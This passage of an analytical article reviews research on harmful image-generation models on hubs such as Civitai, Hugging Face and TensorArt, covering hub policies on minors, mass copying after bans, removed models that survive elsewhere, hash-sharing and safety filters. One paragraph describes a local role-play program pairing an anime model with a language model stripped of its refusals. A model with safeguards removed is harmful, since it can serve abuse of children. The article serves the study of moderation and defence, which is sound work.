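Wang and colleagues tested a sample of 170 models, about 11 for each type of use. Another AI model scored the resulting images for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. On requests for the use they advertised, the models averaged 3.42, compared with 3.07 for their base models. Two experts checked 100 of the scored images but none from the minors category, so the study contains no human-checked evidence of what those models can draw.

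The two averages differ only slightly. If a base model already scores 3.07 without an add-on, deleting the add-on may reduce convenience and consistency more than ability. But the averages cover uses as different as gore and spam, and the difference could be much larger for any one use.

### Which policies mention minors

In the study's coding, Shakker and TensorArt are the two hubs whose policies don't mention sexual content with minors.

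| Hub | Minors in sexual contexts | Explicit sexual content | Some criminal conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Hugging Face | Restricted | Not mentioned | Restricted |
| LiblibAI | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| ModelScope | Restricted | Restricted | Not mentioned |
| SeaArt | Restricted | Restricted | Restricted |
| Shakker | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Restricted |
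| TensorArt | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Restricted |

Criminal law applies to Shakker, TensorArt and their users despite the gap in the two hubs' policies, and both hubs restrict some criminal conduct in general terms. A hub may also announce rules outside the document that the researchers coded. The researchers found nothing about sexual content of any kind in TensorArt's terms, which they cite as a 2023 document, but 404 Media reported that TensorArt restricted pornographic models in 2025.

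An explicit rule is still better, because uploaders know what is allowed and moderators can cite the rule when they remove a drawing that may be legal. But a hub may not enforce its rule, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,105 entries each hub held, so their data can't show whether the five hubs with a rule had fewer such models.

### The copies of April 24

On April 23, 2025, Civitai announced the bans on incest, diapers and other content, which 404 Media attributed to pressure from payment processors. The largest burst of copying in the study came the next day. The archive accounted for 62% of the entries created that month, and 79% of those were copied from Civitai on April 24. Civitai's own 451 new entries are part of the remaining 38%, so the archive must have added more than 570 copies that day.

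Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced where developers put their models. The timing fits, but one person or program working through a list could have made all the copies without any developer deciding to move. Whoever did this may have been reacting to Civitai's announcement, or may have already planned a bulk import for that week.

The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes only models with prohibited or restricted uses. If the archive copied thousands of landscape and architecture models that day too, the burst of copying would look less like an attempt to avoid the new rules. It would also help to know whether the rules affected the copied models.

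The models did not leave Civitai. People added 446 new entries there in May, almost the same number as in April. Uploads in the banned categories may have fallen while others rose, so the steady total doesn't show that the rules failed. The researchers updated their data in May 2026, so both monthly figures probably leave out models that Civitai had removed by then. Because Civitai had already banned sexual content with minors in 2023, the April events are weak evidence of how uploaders respond to a stricter rule on young-looking characters.

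The cause is much clearer for the ban on models of real people a month later. Users organised to save those models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another hub, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many of the uploaders had downloaded the models rather than made them, so a maker who accepts a ban can't ensure that the model disappears.

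### 997 models that outlived their pages

The archive still listed 997 models that were no longer on Civitai. They make up 12% of the archive's entries and 4% of all entries in the study. Calculating the chance that a removed model survives would also require the total number of such models that Civitai removed. The 997 survivors would be about half of 2,000 removed models, but only about 5% of 20,000.

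Wang and colleagues describe the 997 models as banned, but they don't explain how they ruled out models that uploaders had deleted themselves. They also don't say how many of the 997 were in the minors category. The figure does show that models often remain publicly available after their Civitai pages are deleted.

About 69% of the archive's entries had a direct download link. Most of these linked to files on Civitai, and those links would presumably stop working once Civitai deleted the files. A quarter of the entries also had a copy at one mainstream hosting company, where 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 files. That company could remove much of the archive's backup storage by reviewing those accounts. However, its moderators rely heavily on users' reports, and four-fifths of the collections had no description, so visitors have little reason to report them.

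Hubs also copy models from one another to offer a larger catalogue. Including the archive, they had mirrored 41% of the entries in the study. Civitai was the main source, and one hub had taken 93% of its flagged models from there. A hub that copies a model from Civitai but doesn't check whether Civitai later removes it will keep its copy.

When a hub removes a model, it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded to private computers. The flagged models still on Civitai averaged 1,549 downloads each. A few very popular files raise that average, and some people download the same file twice, but even a model with 50 downloads may have dozens of copies outside the hub.

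### General models and replacements

An earlier study of Civitai shows how much a search for specialised models leaves out. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers 87,042 models and 2.7 million images posted up to December 2023. The researchers used ChatGPT to sort the most common tags into themes, corrected the results by hand, and found sexual themes in 17% of the models but 72% of the images. The image figure is broad because it includes tags such as "sexy attire".

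Of the sexual images, 37% came from models that nobody had labelled as sexual, because users had asked general models for sexual pictures. Removing every model labelled as sexual would have left the sources of more than a third of those images in place. Wei and colleagues had no category for minors, so this share may be different for images of young-looking characters.

The two studies can't show whether Civitai has improved, because they used different methods. Wei and colleagues counted 14,773 sexual models in late 2023 by examining the tags of every model they could collect. Wang and colleagues found 10,678 entries for all 17 uses on Civitai in 2026 by searching for 99 terms. The first study also predates Illustrious and Civitai's checks on finished pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* has a similar limit, since it missed any models that uploaders hadn't tagged "Celebrity".

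People can also replace a removed model. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines Civitai's bounty system, where users offer to pay for content they want made. Outside the hubs, Wang and colleagues traced 668 entries to one commission business, which offered LoRAs of 649 characters and art styles and listed 914 completed orders. Its models were mainly pornographic or copied characters from existing series, and the researchers don't link the business to minors. But a business that can fill 914 orders can easily remake a deleted LoRA, especially if it has kept the training pictures.

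### Sharing lists of removed files

Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share identifiers of the models they remove, such as the digital fingerprints (hashes) that Civitai already keeps. Another hub can compare these with the hashes of its own files without receiving the models, which may be illegal to possess.

Civitai's internal list shows that this works for exact copies. Portnoff and Simpson report that by April 2025 the company had blocked 380 attempts to upload models optimized for AI-generated CSAM and removed 258 that it already hosted. The count of blocked uploads is doubtful because Thorn (2025) summarises an October 2024 update in which Civitai had already claimed more than 400, and a running total can't fall unless someone corrected it or changed what it counted.

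Thorn also maintains a list, which other companies can use, of models verified as optimized for AI-generated CSAM, for example through training on real CSAM. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, checks uploads against this list and found no matches on its hosted service. This is weak evidence about how common such models are, because people who have them may avoid commercial services.

A file's fingerprint changes whenever the file does. Suppose someone retrains the railway engineer's LoRA to make sexual pictures of her as a child, and Civitai removes the retrained version. A shared list of fingerprints would stop another hub from hosting that file, but not a later version, even one that produced the same pictures. Hubs could instead compare the models' parameters, which might reveal a closely related model. But the engineer's original, innocent LoRA is closely related too, so a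 person would still have to review each match.

Shared lists can also spread mistakes. If Civitai wrongly removed an adult character's LoRA and five other hubs blocked it automatically, the uploader would have to appeal to six companies. Hubs also have different rules, and one that allows fetish content has no reason to adopt Civitai's April 2025 bans. Each entry should state the reason for removal, and hubs should do their own review of drawn characters before blocking anything. According to Thorn, Civitai already tells NCMEC which model made an offending image when it knows, so some of the evidence for these entries exists.

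### Checks by companies that run models

Two companies that run image models on their own servers for other businesses offered 3,930 of the flagged entries, including 136 from the minors category. One company offered all but two of the 3,930. Wang and colleagues matched names and identifiers in the companies' catalogues, but did not test which requests the companies would refuse.

These companies can check each request and each finished picture, so their checks can work on a modified model. If the retrained engineer LoRA produces a sexual picture of a child, they can catch the picture even if the LoRA's fingerprint isn't on a list. The companies are also few and easier to identify than anonymous uploaders.

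The checks vary widely in quality. The researchers tried five safety filters on six of the flagged models, using 34 harmful requests for each. The best filter responded to 96% of the attempts, while one bundled with a popular software library responded to 17%. Because all the requests were harmful, a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment did not measure whether a filter can block sexual pictures of children without also blocking those of adults with large eyes and soft faces, which is the harder test for an anime service.

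These checks don't cover software that people install at home. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 projects on GitHub that use flagged models, including 15 projects designed for harmful purposes. One is a sexual role-play program that runs on users' own computers. It combines an anime model with a language model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and one of its characters is a 17-year-old girl. They did not report any abusive images from the program, but nobody outside would see any that a user made. GitHub can remove the project but not the copies people have installed.

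### Screening datasets and delaying release

The researchers also want hosts to screen training datasets, which in principle would act before a model exists, earlier than the other remedies. But only 26 of the 23,947 entries named their training datasets in the designated field, all 26 on Hugging Face. Most of the flagged models are LoRAs, which people can train at home on a small private folder of pictures. Screening is more useful on sites that train LoRAs for their users, as Civitai does.

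| Remedy | Exact copy on another hub | Modified file | Private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list of removed files | Works if the hub checks the list | Usually fails | Works only in software that checks the list |
| Checks by companies that run models | Works for pictures they generate | Can work | No effect |
| Screening datasets | No effect on existing models | No effect on existing models | Helps only if the maker needs a hosted dataset |

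Invoke's downloadable software also blocks the models on Thorn's list, but the company receives no data from home installations and can't tell how often this happens. People can choose other software that doesn't check the list.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026) recommends that developers clean their data more thoroughly and release image models in stages, with controlled testing between them. It also recommends that long-term research archives, which normally promise to keep everything, adopt rules for removing models in special cases. The paper mainly concerns photorealistic models, and it warns that badly drafted laws could criminalize researchers who share open models. Staged release would suit the developer of a large anime base model better than a hobbyist who makes a LoRA in an evening. The developer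 can correct a fault for everyone during testing because no outsider has the file yet.
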